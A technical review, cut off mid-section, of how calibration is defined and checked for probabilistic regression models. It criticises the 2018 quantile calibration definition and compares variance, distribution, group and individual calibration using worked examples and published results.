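# Quantile Calibration for Regression: Critiques and Refinements of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's 2018 Definition

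## The 2018 definition, how it is applied, and what it fails to detect

A regression model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or next week's sales. A probabilistic regression model predicts a distribution over the possible numbers, which also shows how far the outcome may fall from the best guess. The model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a weather model's 90% intervals contain the temperature on only 70% of days, the model is miscalibrated, and people who plan around its intervals run more risk than they think.

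Forecasts of yes-or-no events are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is harder to define for regression, because each forecast is an entire distribution and is typically compared with a single outcome. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, addressed this by proposing a definition that pools all the cases, together with a simple way to repair forecasts that fail it. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls the resulting coverage requirement the working definition of calibration in machine learning. Because of the pooling, a forecast can meet the definition and still be wrong for every input.

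### Quantiles, PIT values and the condition

For an input x, the model issues a forecast CDF F, where F(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. The p-quantile, F⁻¹(p), is the value that the outcome should fall below with probability p. For example, if a temperature forecast is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, its 95% quantile is 23.3 °C. If the temperature turns out to be 22 °C, the probability integral transform (PIT) value is F(22) = 0.84, which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the actual outcome. A PIT value near 1 means the outcome was high in the predicted range, and a value near 0 means it was low.

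Kuleshov and colleagues count a forecaster as calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes below the predicted p-quantile tends to p as cases accumulate. When the cases are independent draws from one population, it is enough that

P(Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p)) = p for all p in [0, 1],

where F_X is the forecast CDF for a random input X. The probability runs over inputs and outcomes together. For continuous forecasts, an outcome lies at or below its p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most p, so the condition amounts to PIT values that are uniform on [0, 1] once all inputs are pooled. It also fixes the coverage of intervals: the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles contains 90% of outcomes, averaged over inputs.

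Statisticians had used this criterion for decades. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed PIT values for judging forecasts using only forecast-outcome pairs. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), the economist Francis Diebold and coauthors later popularized the check. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, formally defined it as probabilistic calibration. Their definition uses the true distributions behind the data, which nobody observes, whereas the 2018 definition uses observed frequencies. Gneiting and colleagues proved that the two agree in the long run, under a mild limit on how strongly the outcomes depend on one another.

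The 2018 condition is now also called average calibration or quantile calibration, but the second name is ambiguous. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses "quantile calibration" for the stricter requirement that, among cases with the same predicted p-quantile, a fraction p of outcomes fall below it. The 2018 condition pools all cases, whatever their forecasts. That paper calls the 2018 condition "probabilistic calibration" or, in a variant that differs only when forecasts or outcomes are discrete, "unconditional quantile calibration".

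### How to check a forecast and repair it

The check starts from PIT values on cases held out of training. For a set of levels p₁, …, p_m, the analyst computes p̂_j, the fraction of PIT values that are at most p_j, and plots p̂_j against p_j. A calibrated forecaster gives a diagonal line. Kuleshov and colleagues condense the plot into a calibration error, Σ w_j (p_j − p̂_j)², and set every weight w_j to 1 in their experiments. With those weights the score is a sum rather than an average, so it grows when the analyst adds levels, and two scores are comparable only if they use the same levels. The score also can't be meaningfully compared with other measures of calibration error, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) points out for a later metric with a similar purpose.

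A histogram of the PIT values helps diagnose miscalibration. It should be flat, and Gneiting and colleagues read a U shape as a sign that the distributions are too narrow, a hump as a sign that they are too wide, and a slope as a sign of bias. Chance alone causes some departure from flatness, which can be large when there are few cases. For a plot of the coverage of central intervals, Valentin uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to derive that a perfectly calibrated model's curve has a 95% probability of staying within √(ln 40 / 2N) of the diagonal at every level, where N is the number of cases. That is about 0.14 for 100 cases and 0.07 for 365. A model judged calibrated on 100 cases could therefore have "90%" intervals that really cover 80%.

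The 2018 repair, quantile recalibration, learns one increasing map R from [0, 1] to [0, 1] and applies it to every forecast CDF, so that R(F(y)) replaces F(y). The correct R is the distribution function of the PIT values, so R(p) is the probability that a PIT value is at most p. Kuleshov and colleagues estimate it by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the nominal 95% quantile, so R maps 0.95 to 0.80. The old 95% quantile becomes the 80% quantile, and the new 95% quantile is higher.

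Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on a separate calibration set, or by cross-validation, and drawing the final plot on data not used to fit the model or R. In their experiments, they fitted R on the training set, having noticed no significant overfitting. On eight UCI benchmark datasets, recalibration lowered the test-set calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on "auto". With Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on two, from 0.053 to 0.057 on "mpg" and from 0.073 to 0.083 on "bank".

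Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon also tried recalibration on larger tasks. The calibration error of a network that estimates depth from photographs fell from 0.055 to 0.024. In a simulated grocery business, a planning agent that used recalibrated demand forecasts earned $61,690 per store, against $60,894 and $60,082 for agents that used two rival uncertainty methods. The margin is small, and the comparison omits the same network without recalibration, so it is weak evidence that recalibration increased earnings.

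### Two groups with different noise

An example shows how weak the condition is. Suppose half the inputs belong to a quiet group, whose outcomes follow N(0, 1), and half to a noisy group, whose outcomes follow N(0, 9), a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. The ideal forecaster predicts each group's own distribution, so its 90% intervals are ±1.64 for the quiet group and ±4.93 for the noisy one.

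The pooled forecaster ignores the groups and predicts the overall mixture for every case, with CDF ½Φ(y) + ½Φ(y/3), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. This is the distribution of outcomes across the whole population, so the PIT values are exactly uniform and the forecaster is calibrated in the 2018 sense. Its 90% interval is always ±3.85, which covers 99.99% of quiet outcomes and 80% of noisy ones, for an average of 90%. The interval is more than twice as wide as necessary for quiet cases, and noisy outcomes fall outside it 20% of the time, twice the nominal rate.

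Kuleshov and colleagues themselves note that the overall distribution of outcomes satisfies their definition although it ignores the input. Gneiting and colleagues had already shown that less obvious errors can also go undetected. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, they drew a mean μ from N(0, 1) and then an outcome from N(μ, 1). One forecaster knew μ and predicted N(μ, 1). A "climatological" forecaster, the counterpart of the pooled one, always predicted N(0, 2). An "unfocused" forecaster knew μ but blended the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, due to Hamill, chose at random in each round among three flawed forecasts, two biased in opposite directions and one with too wide a spread. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and the 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes.

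Recalibration can make matters worse, because it removes the one warning that the check does give. Let a reversed forecaster predict the two spreads the wrong way round, N(0, 9) for the quiet group and N(0, 1) for the noisy one. At first the calibration plot looks bad, as it should: the nominal 90% intervals cover nearly every quiet outcome but only 42% of noisy ones, or 71% overall. The PIT values have the distribution function

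R(p) = ½Φ(3Φ⁻¹(p)) + ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/3).

Applying R turns the quiet group's forecast CDF into ½Φ(y) + ½Φ(y/9) and the noisy group's into ½Φ(3y) + ½Φ(y/3). The PIT values are now exactly uniform and the plot is diagonal. Yet the quiet group's 90% interval is ±11.5, seven times too wide, and the noisy group's is ±3.84, which covers 80% of outcomes. R depends only on the forecast probability, so it adjusts every forecast by the same rule and cannot correct a model that is mistaken about which inputs are noisy.

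### Spreads that carry no information

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, made this into a general objection. The fraction of PIT values at or below p never falls as p rises, so isotonic regression can fit it perfectly. After recalibration, the PIT values are uniform on the recalibration set and uniform up to sampling error on new data. Practically any forecasts, however poor, can therefore reach perfect calibration, even if their spreads have no relation to the actual errors, provided their PIT values do not pile up on single numbers. Levi and colleagues grant that this may be acceptable for a model that predicts the same spread for every input, but they object to it for models that are meant to distinguish more certain inputs from less certain ones.

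One might answer that the fault lies with a repair that is too flexible. Levi and colleagues reply with an example in which nobody repairs anything:

1. The outcome y follows N(0, 1) for every input.
2. For each case the forecaster draws a number z from N(0, 1), independently of the input and the outcome, and sets γ = |z|.
3. It then predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero with scale γ. Its forecast CDF is C(y/γ), where C is the CDF of the standard Cauchy distribution, the one with scale 1.
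4. By symmetry, y/|z| has the same distribution as y/z, and the ratio of two independent standard normal variables is known to follow the standard Cauchy distribution.
5. The PIT value C(y/γ) is thus a standard Cauchy variable passed through its own CDF, which makes it uniform.

The forecaster is exactly calibrated even though its stated uncertainty is random. Its 90% interval is ±6.3γ. When γ is 0.1, the interval is ±0.63 and covers 47% of outcomes; when γ is 2, it is ±12.6 and covers nearly all of them. The correct interval is always ±1.64. Levi and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution because it keeps the algebra short, and add that a version with normal forecasts exists but involves no familiar formula.

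Levi and colleagues also showed this with a trained network. They generated 50,000 cases with x uniform between 0.1 and 1 and y drawn from N(x, x²), so the true standard deviation equals x. They trained a four-layer network to predict y, but drew the predicted standard deviation for each case at random between 1 and 10, so it was unrelated to x and almost always too large. After they fitted the 2018 recalibration on 6,000 separate cases, the calibration plot was almost a perfect diagonal, even though the predicted standard deviations showed no relation to the true ones. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper (2019), they ran the same problem with a network that had learned the standard deviations nearly perfectly. After recalibration, its calibration plot was almost identical to the one for the random standard deviations. They got the same near-perfect diagonal from an object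 detector whose uncertainty outputs they had left untrained.

Quantile recalibration can still help. Levi and colleagues found that when the detector's predicted spreads carried information, quantile recalibration improved them about as much as their own method did. This held even on their own measure, variance calibration, which compares predicted with actual error among cases of similar predicted spread. A single map can improve a model that ranks its inputs correctly by uncertainty but is overconfident throughout. However, the diagonal plot gives no evidence that a model is of this kind.

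### Whether a sharpness requirement closes the gap

Defenders of the 2018 paper can reply that it never presented calibration as sufficient. Kuleshov and colleagues write that useful forecasts must also be sharp, meaning concentrated, and they propose measuring sharpness by the average variance of the predicted distributions, where lower is better. Gneiting and colleagues had already proposed the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. The 2018 method does not maximize sharpness, though. It takes the trained model as given and adjusts only its calibration, which makes the forecasts less sharp if the model was overconfident. The table of UCI results lists accuracy and calibration error but no sharpness scores. A more important question is whether checking the average variance would have caught the bad forecasts.

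Average variance does detect the reversed forecaster. After recalibration, its forecasts have variance 41 for the quiet group and 4.6 for the noisy one, an average of 22.8, against 5 for the ideal forecaster. But the pooled forecaster's variance is also exactly 5. This follows from a theorem of Gneiting and colleagues. If a calibrated forecaster issues the same distribution for every case, its variance is at least the average of the true variances, and the two are equal if and only if all the true means are equal. Both groups here have mean zero. Average variance therefore rises when a pooled forecast ignores differences in the mean, but not when it ignores differences in spread, which an uncertainty estimate is meant to capture.

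The measure can even favour a wrong forecast over the truth. Gneiting and colleagues show how to construct calibrated forecasts that are sharper than the ideal ones. In the two-group example, one such forecaster gives the noisy group an equal mixture of N(0, 9) and N(0, 3), and the quiet group an equal mixture of N(0, 3) and N(0, 1). At every level, a surplus of outcomes below the quantile in one group cancels a shortfall in the other, so the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform. Its variances are 6 and 2, which average 4. Anyone who picked the sharpest calibrated forecaster would choose this one over the correct one.

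A proper scoring rule does better because it assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by predicting the true distribution. The standard example is the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome. All four forecasters below satisfy the 2018 condition exactly.

| Forecaster | 90% half-width (quiet / noisy) | Actual coverage (quiet / noisy) | Average variance | Expected log score |
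|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.64 / 4.93 | 90% / 90% | 5 | 1.97 |
| Blended | 2.32 / 4.02 | 98% / 82% | 4 | 2.03 |
| Pooled | 3.85 / 3.85 | 99.99% / 80% | 5 | 2.15 |
| Reversed, recalibrated | 11.5 / 3.84 | 100% / 80% | 22.8 | 2.38 |

The log score ranks the ideal forecaster ahead of the pooled one. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, it also ranked the ideal forecaster first, with a score of 1.41 against 1.75 for the climatological forecaster. They caution that the log score is not robust, because a single outcome where the predicted density is very low can dominate the average. They suggest the continuous ranked probability score as a more robust alternative. It uses the CDF instead of the density, and it also ranked the ideal forecaster first.

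Scoring rules are also limited, because they can only compare forecasts. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) observes that a calibrated forecast from long-run averages differs from an ideal one only in the information behind it, and a score cannot reveal information that no competing forecast has used. An analyst who has only the pooled forecaster sees a flat histogram, an average variance of 5 and a log score of 2.15. The analyst has no evidence that a log score of 1.97 was possible until someone builds a forecaster that takes the group into account.

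## Calibration among cases that receive the same forecast

The 2018 condition misses errors because it pools cases with very different forecasts. One repair is to compare outcomes with forecasts only among cases that received the same or similar forecasts, as calibration for yes-or-no events already does. In regression, two forecasts are seldom identical, so a definition has to specify which features must match. Variance calibration matches only the predicted variance, and distribution calibration matches the entire predicted distribution.

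### Variance calibration

Levi and colleagues call a forecaster calibrated if, among all cases given the same predicted variance, the mean squared error equals that variance:

E[(Y − μ(X))² | σ²(X) = v] = v for every v,

where μ(X) and σ²(X) are the predicted mean and variance. Because an exact value of v typically occurs only once in a dataset, the check groups similar values:

1. Sort the test cases by predicted standard deviation and cut them into N bins of equal size.
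2. In each bin j, compute RMV(j), the square root of the average predicted variance, and RMSE(j), the root mean squared error of the predicted means.
3. Plot RMSE against RMV. A calibrated forecaster gives a diagonal line.
4. Average the relative gaps to get the expected normalized calibration error, ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

This check detects the reversed forecaster's miscalibration even after quantile recalibration. The forecaster then predicts a standard deviation of 6.40 for the quiet group, where the true value is 1, and 2.13 for the noisy group, where it is 3. With one bin per group, the relative gaps are 84% and 41%, so the ENCE is 62%. The check also flagged the network to which Levi and colleagues had given random standard deviations.

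ENCE penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution because it divides by the predicted spread. A predicted standard deviation that is three times too small adds a gap of 200%, while one that is three times too large adds 67%.

A forecaster that predicts the same spread for every case can score an ENCE of zero, provided that spread matches its overall error. This shows that ENCE doesn't capture sharpness, although *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* describes it as capturing both sharpness and accuracy. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean, and treat higher values as better. This is a weak safeguard, because the ideal and reversed forecasters both have a coefficient of 0.5, and because the correct value is zero if the noise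 is constant.

Variance calibration also does not test the shape of the distribution. If the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the forecast is N(0, 1), the variance is right but the 50% interval, ±0.67, never contains the outcome. Variance calibration can also miss bias. A forecast of N(1, 2) for outcomes that follow N(0, 1) is variance-calibrated because the squared bias accounts for the extra variance. Both forecasts fail the 2018 condition, while the reversed forecaster meets it without being variance-calibrated.

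### Rescaling every standard deviation by one factor

Levi and colleagues repair a forecaster by multiplying all its predicted standard deviations by a single factor s, which they fit by maximum likelihood on held-out cases. For normal forecasts, let z_t = (y_t − μ_t)/σ_t be the standardized error of case t. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of T cases is

T log s + Σ z_t² / (2s²).

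Its derivative, T/s − Σ z_t²/s³, is zero when

s² = (1/T) Σ (y_t − μ_t)²/σ_t².

The best s² is thus the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. Levi and colleagues print the objective with a minus sign before the sum and T/2 in place of T, in both the preprint and the 2022 journal version. This appears to be a misprint, because the printed expression falls without limit as s approaches zero and so has no minimum.

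Levi and colleagues tested the method on an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. The detector predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. They trained it on everyday images, fitted s on about 6,000 road scenes from the KITTI benchmark, and measured ENCE on about 1,500 other scenes containing 37,000 objects. The fitted values of s were between 1.1 and 1.2, so the detector had been overconfident.

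| Output | ENCE before | After scaling by s | After quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Quantile recalibration did better on the two position outputs, and scaling did better on width and height. Levi and colleagues concede that the 2018 algorithm "still shows good results", although they reject the definition behind it.

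The two repairs give similar results because they do nearly the same thing to normal forecasts. Quantile recalibration turns the forecast CDF Φ((y − μ)/σ) into R(Φ((y − μ)/σ)), which has the same shape for every case, shifted by μ and stretched by σ. Its standard deviation is therefore σ times a constant, as it is under scaling. This fits the KITTI results, where neither repair changed the coefficient of variation. Scaling therefore can't correct the reversed forecaster either. Its s² is (1/9 + 9)/2 = 4.56, which gives exactly the same standard deviations as quantile recalibration and the same ENCE of 62%.

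### The effect of the number of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ENCE above zero. The RMSE in each bin varies by chance, and these deviations don't cancel because ENCE averages absolute gaps. If the forecast errors are independent and normal with constant spread, the expected ENCE is about √(N/(πM)) for N bins and M test cases. With 15 bins, that is about 10% for 500 cases but only about 1% for the 37,000 KITTI objects, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the errors that remained after recalibration.

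Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, showed this effect by simulation. For 5,000 calibrated cases, ENCE grew in proportion to the square root of the number of bins and reached 5% at 36 bins. For badly miscalibrated forecasts, ENCE barely depended on the number of bins as long as that number was small. ENCE is therefore useful for detecting bad calibration, but a low value is hard to interpret.

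Pernot's solution is to compute ENCE for many numbers of bins, N, fit a straight line against √N, and read off the intercept. If the 95% confidence interval for the intercept includes zero, the data are consistent with calibration. Pernot applied this to 13,885 predicted molecular energies, for which earlier researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and called it low. The intercept was 1.9%, which is small but significantly above zero. In two materials datasets that other researchers had already recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) adds that each bin should hold at least 30 cases, and that the fit should exclude very small values of N, where the relationship is often not linear.

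Fixed bins remain in use. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) cites Pernot's result but uses 15 bins throughout for consistency across methods. This choice is reasonable for ranking methods on one test set, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with those from a test set of a different size.

### Distribution calibration

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, proposed a stricter condition: among cases given the same forecast distribution, outcomes must follow that distribution. In terms of CDFs,

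P(Y ≤ y | F_X = F) = F(y) for every value y and every forecast F.

Statisticians call this auto-calibration. It implies the 2018 condition, because PIT values that are uniform among the cases given each forecast are also uniform when all the cases are pooled. It also implies variance calibration, since the outcomes in each such set have the predicted mean and variance. The 2018 condition does not imply auto-calibration, because PIT values can be uniform in the pool without being uniform among the cases that share a forecast, as with the recalibrated reversed forecaster.

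Song and colleagues split the expected log score into a calibration loss, which is zero only for a distribution-calibrated forecaster, and a refinement loss, which depends on how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcome distributions. The recalibrated reversed forecaster scores 2.38, against 1.97 for the ideal one. The whole difference is calibration loss, because the reversed forecaster still gives the two groups different forecasts. Replacing each of its two forecasts with the distribution of outcomes that follow it would produce the ideal forecaster.

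Resin and colleagues place the condition at the top of a hierarchy for real-valued outcomes. Below it are conditions that match one feature of the forecast at a time. Threshold calibration, for example, requires that among cases given a 30% chance of falling at or below some value t, 30% do so. The 2018 condition is at the bottom, among those that are easy to check but weak. (Resin and colleagues use "distribution calibration" for a more general family of conditions, of which auto-calibration is the strictest member.)

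They consider auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression, because a typical test set contains each forecast distribution only once, and a single outcome can't confirm a distribution. Yes-or-no events don't have this problem, since each forecast is a single number that many cases can share. For such events, the 2018 condition with randomized PIT values is equivalent to auto-calibration.

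Checking the intermediate conditions takes many separate diagrams, and a forecaster can meet them without being calibrated among cases that receive the same forecast. Resin and colleagues construct a forecaster that uses six distributions over three ordered outcomes and meets the 2018 condition, threshold calibration and the corresponding condition on quantiles. Yet when it gives the outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, they occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

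### Learning a different correction for each forecast

Anyone trying to enforce distribution calibration also has only one outcome per forecast. GP-Beta, the method of Song and colleagues, deals with this by borrowing outcomes from cases with similar forecasts. It replaces each forecast probability q = F(y) with

1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c.

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the forecast unchanged. Values of a and b above 1 narrow the distribution, values below 1 widen it, and c shifts it. Quantile recalibration applies one map to every forecast, whereas GP-Beta lets a, b and c vary smoothly with the predicted mean and standard deviation. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model for unknown smooth functions, to learn how they vary.

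Song and colleagues illustrated GP-Beta with 360 points scattered around two lines, y = 0.5x and y = 0. Ordinary linear regression fitted a single line between them, with a normal distribution around it. That forecast was already close to quantile-calibrated, so the 2018 recalibration method hardly changed it. GP-Beta recovered one peak where the lines meet and two where they separate. But the example suits GP-Beta, because the predicted mean rises steadily with x and matching cases by forecast therefore amounts to matching them by input.

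They then compared log scores on six UCI datasets, using four kinds of model. The table shows some of the results. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the range over four settings of GP-Beta.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Quantile recalibration | GP-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Boston housing | 3.04 | 3.20 | 2.83 to 2.85 |
| Linear regression, energy | 5.94 | 5.37 | 5.44 to 5.56 |
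| Neural network, airfoil | 5.96 | 5.04 | 3.67 to 3.78 |
| Neural network, strength | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.16 |
| Gaussian process, forest fires | 1.84 | −0.41 | 1.63 to 2.24 |

GP-Beta usually has the best log score, but the comparison is unfair to quantile recalibration. Isotonic regression produces a step function, so the recalibrated density is zero on the flat parts and spikes at the jumps, which can distort the log score in either direction. In the forest-fire data, about half the outcomes are exactly zero, and Song and colleagues suspect that a jump near zero produced the score of −0.41. The pinball loss avoids this distortion because it evaluates quantiles instead of densities. On this loss, quantile recalibration slightly beat GP-Beta for the neural network on the strength data (462 against 465 to 466), although quantile recalibration had the worse log score.

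Some of the gains also have little to do with uncertainty. On the airfoil data, GP-Beta cut the neural network's mean squared error from 1,032 to between 62 and 64, so it mostly corrected poor predictions. Song and colleagues also trained the models and the calibrators on the same cases. A model's errors on its training data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data, so a calibrator fitted to them can leave overconfidence uncorrected.

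Kuleshov later moved to the stricter condition as well. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, call quantile calibration a "limited notion" and enforce distribution calibration with a simpler method. They observe that the correct repair replaces each forecast F with the distribution of outcomes among cases given F, which is an ordinary estimation problem if a few numbers can describe F. Their procedure has three steps:

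1. Summarize each forecast in a held-out calibration set by nine of its quantiles, from 10% to 90%.
2. Train a small neural network that takes these nine numbers and a level τ and predicts the τ-quantile of the outcome. Its training objective is the pinball loss, averaged over random levels.
3. Pass each new forecast through this network to obtain the corrected quantiles.

On eight UCI datasets, Kuleshov and Deshpande held out 15% of the training data for this purpose, up to 500 cases. The largest gain was for Bayesian linear regression on the "yacht" data, where the average pinball loss fell from 2.43 to 0.35, against 2.37 with quantile recalibration and 1.27 with GP-Beta. But the mean absolute error also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90, so this gain too came largely from better point predictions. The other differences were mostly small. On "mpg", for example, the same model's loss fell from 0.92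 to 0.90. In their table, the new method did worse than quantile recalibration for a Bayesian neural network on "cpu" (31.3 against 28.6), although Kuleshov and Deshpande write that it improves on the 2018 method "without ever being worse".

Their guarantee holds if the cases are independent draws from one population and the network's expected loss approaches the best achievable as the calibration set grows. The calibration error then tends to zero, and the corrected forecasts score no worse than the originals, up to an error that also vanishes. They assume that the network learns well enough and support this with experiments. They also say that sharpness will probably get worse. Because the pinball loss combines calibration with sharpness, their results don't directly show that the corrected forecasts are distribution-calibrated.

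### A direct test of distribution calibration

Jung, Kelen and Benczúr (2026), in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration*, tested distribution calibration directly, using a method Widmann and colleagues published in 2021. The test pairs each forecast with its actual outcome, pairs it again with a random draw from that forecast, and compares the two sets of pairs. If the forecaster is distribution-calibrated, the two sets have the same distribution. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two pairs are, so it works even when no forecast occurs twice.

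Jung and colleagues also proposed a repair that assumes no particular form for the correction. For a new forecast, it weights each outcome in the calibration set by how closely that case's forecast resembles the new one. The weighted outcomes form the corrected distribution, so it can't assign any probability to values outside the range of those outcomes.

Jung and colleagues tried their method on 11 datasets and four kinds of model, with 20 repetitions each. Except on very small test sets, the test generally rejected distribution calibration for the uncorrected models and for those corrected by quantile recalibration or GP-Beta. It rejected distribution calibration much less often for the new method. The 2018 method still produced the most uniform PIT values. The results are good evidence that passing the 2018 check is a poor indicator of distribution calibration. They are weaker evidence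 for the new repair, because the test and the repair used the same kernel to measure similarity between forecasts. GP-Beta was also at a disadvantage, since its software accepts only normal forecasts and Jung and colleagues had to approximate the other models' forecasts with normal ones.

The new repair needs plenty of data. For a network with normal forecasts on the "naval" data, it cut the continuous ranked probability score, a measure of overall forecast quality where lower is better, to 0.42 times the uncorrected model's score. Quantile recalibration cut it to 0.88 times. On "yacht", with only about 55 cases for recalibration, the new repair raised the network's score to 1.28 times the original, and a Bayesian neural network's to 1.61 times. Adding the calibration cases to the training data instead often gave comparable scores, but the resulting models were still miscalibrated.

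### The pooled forecast still passes

The table applies the new checks to the four forecasters from the two-group example.

| Forecaster | ENCE | Coefficient of variation | Distribution-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Blended | 26% | 0.27 | No |
| Pooled | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed, recalibrated | 62% | 0.50 | No |

The blended and reversed forecasters fail both conditions, but the pooled forecaster passes, even though its intervals are wrong for each group. It gives every case the same forecast, so the cases that share its forecast are the whole population, and the population's outcomes follow the forecast distribution.

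More generally, Jung and colleagues prove that a forecaster is distribution-calibrated whenever it predicts the true distribution of outcomes given some function of the input. The function may keep all, some or none of the information in the input, and for the pooled forecaster it keeps none. Recalibration that uses only the forecast cannot recover the information the function discarded. Resin and colleagues note that auto-calibration is the strongest condition that can be stated using only forecasts and outcomes, so a check that rejects the pooled forecaster must use the inputs.

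## Calibration for subgroups, individual inputs and particular outcomes

A check that uses the inputs can test whether a forecaster is calibrated for particular kinds of case. Suppose the outcome always lies below the predicted median for men and above it for women. If men make up half the cases, half of all outcomes fall below the median, as the 2018 definition requires, even though the predicted median is too high for every man and too low for every woman. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, use this example to argue for stricter conditions than the 2018 definition.

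### Groups and single inputs

Zhao and colleagues compare four conditions. All of them require uniform PIT values, but over different sets of inputs:

- Average calibration, the 2018 condition, pools all inputs.
- Group calibration applies to each of several subsets that the analyst chooses in advance.
- Adversarial group calibration applies to every subset above a given size, including subsets that nobody thought to check.
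- Individual calibration applies at each single input.

Individual calibration implies adversarial group calibration, which implies group calibration for any groups above the minimum size. Group calibration implies average calibration if the groups partition the population. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, is individually calibrated only if it predicts the true distribution of outcomes for every input.

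The paper measures error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which here is the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

∫₀¹ |G(p) − p| dp,

where G(p) is the probability that a PIT value is at most p. The distance ranges from 0 to 0.5. The pooled forecaster from the two-group example scores 0 over the whole population but 0.074 in each group.

If the analyst knows the groups, they can correct the miscalibration by fitting a separate quantile recalibration map in each one. In the two-group example, this turns both the pooled and the reversed forecaster into the ideal one, because all inputs in a group share one outcome distribution. When inputs within a group have different outcome distributions, it corrects calibration only on average across the group. Each group also needs enough cases. With 150, the smallest number that Zhao and colleagues accept for the named groups in their experiment,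 chance alone can move a calibrated forecaster's curve 0.11 away from the diagonal.

### Why data cannot confirm individual calibration

Like most forecast distributions, most inputs occur only once in a dataset. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test can get around this for a deterministic forecaster. Consider any test that takes a finite dataset and returns "yes" or "no", and suppose that inputs never repeat. The proof compares two possible worlds:

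1. In the first world, outcomes vary randomly around what the inputs predict. The forecaster may be perfect, and the test returns "yes" with some probability κ.
2. In the second world, every possible input has one fixed outcome, which came from a single earlier draw from the same distribution. The outcome is then a function g of the input, with no remaining noise.
3. Because inputs never repeat, data from the second world, averaged over the possible functions g, look exactly like data from the first. For at least one g, the test therefore returns "yes" with probability κ or more.
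4. With that g, the PIT value at each input is one fixed number, whose distance from uniform is at least 0.25. The forecaster fails at every input, yet it passes the test at least as often as before.

A similar argument applies to adversarial group calibration. In the second world, at least half the inputs have PIT values on the same side of 0.5, and the error on that group is at least 0.125.

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that even the true distribution would fail in the second world, because a fixed outcome can't have uniform PIT values. The objection is weak because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the proof also works if the second world has a tiny amount of noise, and the true distribution would then pass.

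A better reply is that g must jump erratically between neighbouring inputs. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the true quantiles change gradually with the input, so similar cases can be used in place of repeated ones. Their method trains an ordinary regression model on half the data and computes its errors on the other half. For a new input, it adds the quantiles of the errors at nearby inputs to the model's prediction.

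They prove that the mean squared error of an estimated quantile shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, for n cases and d input features. No method can do better under their assumptions. Cutting this error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with one feature, but a million times as much with ten. Approximate individual calibration is therefore realistic when few features matter and the analyst is willing to assume smoothness. Zhao and colleagues had already considered such assumptions, but thought them hard to verify and less useful as the number of features grows.

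### Forecasts with a random seed

Their own solution is to randomize the forecast. The forecaster receives the input x and a random seed r, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and returns a forecast CDF h[x, r]. Individual calibration now requires uniform PIT values at each input over the randomness in both the outcome and the seed. It is sufficient that

h[x, r](y) ≈ r

for nearly all inputs, outcomes and seeds, so that the PIT value roughly equals the seed. Suppose the temperature will be 20 °C and the forecasts are normal with standard deviation 2 °C. A seed of 0.9 should produce a forecast centred on 17.4 °C, which makes 20 °C its 90% quantile, and a seed of 0.1 should produce one centred on 22.6 °C. Each forecast is off-centre, but the direction is random, so no group consistently gets forecasts that are too high or too low. One outcome per input is enough to check the condition, because the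 analyst knows the seed.

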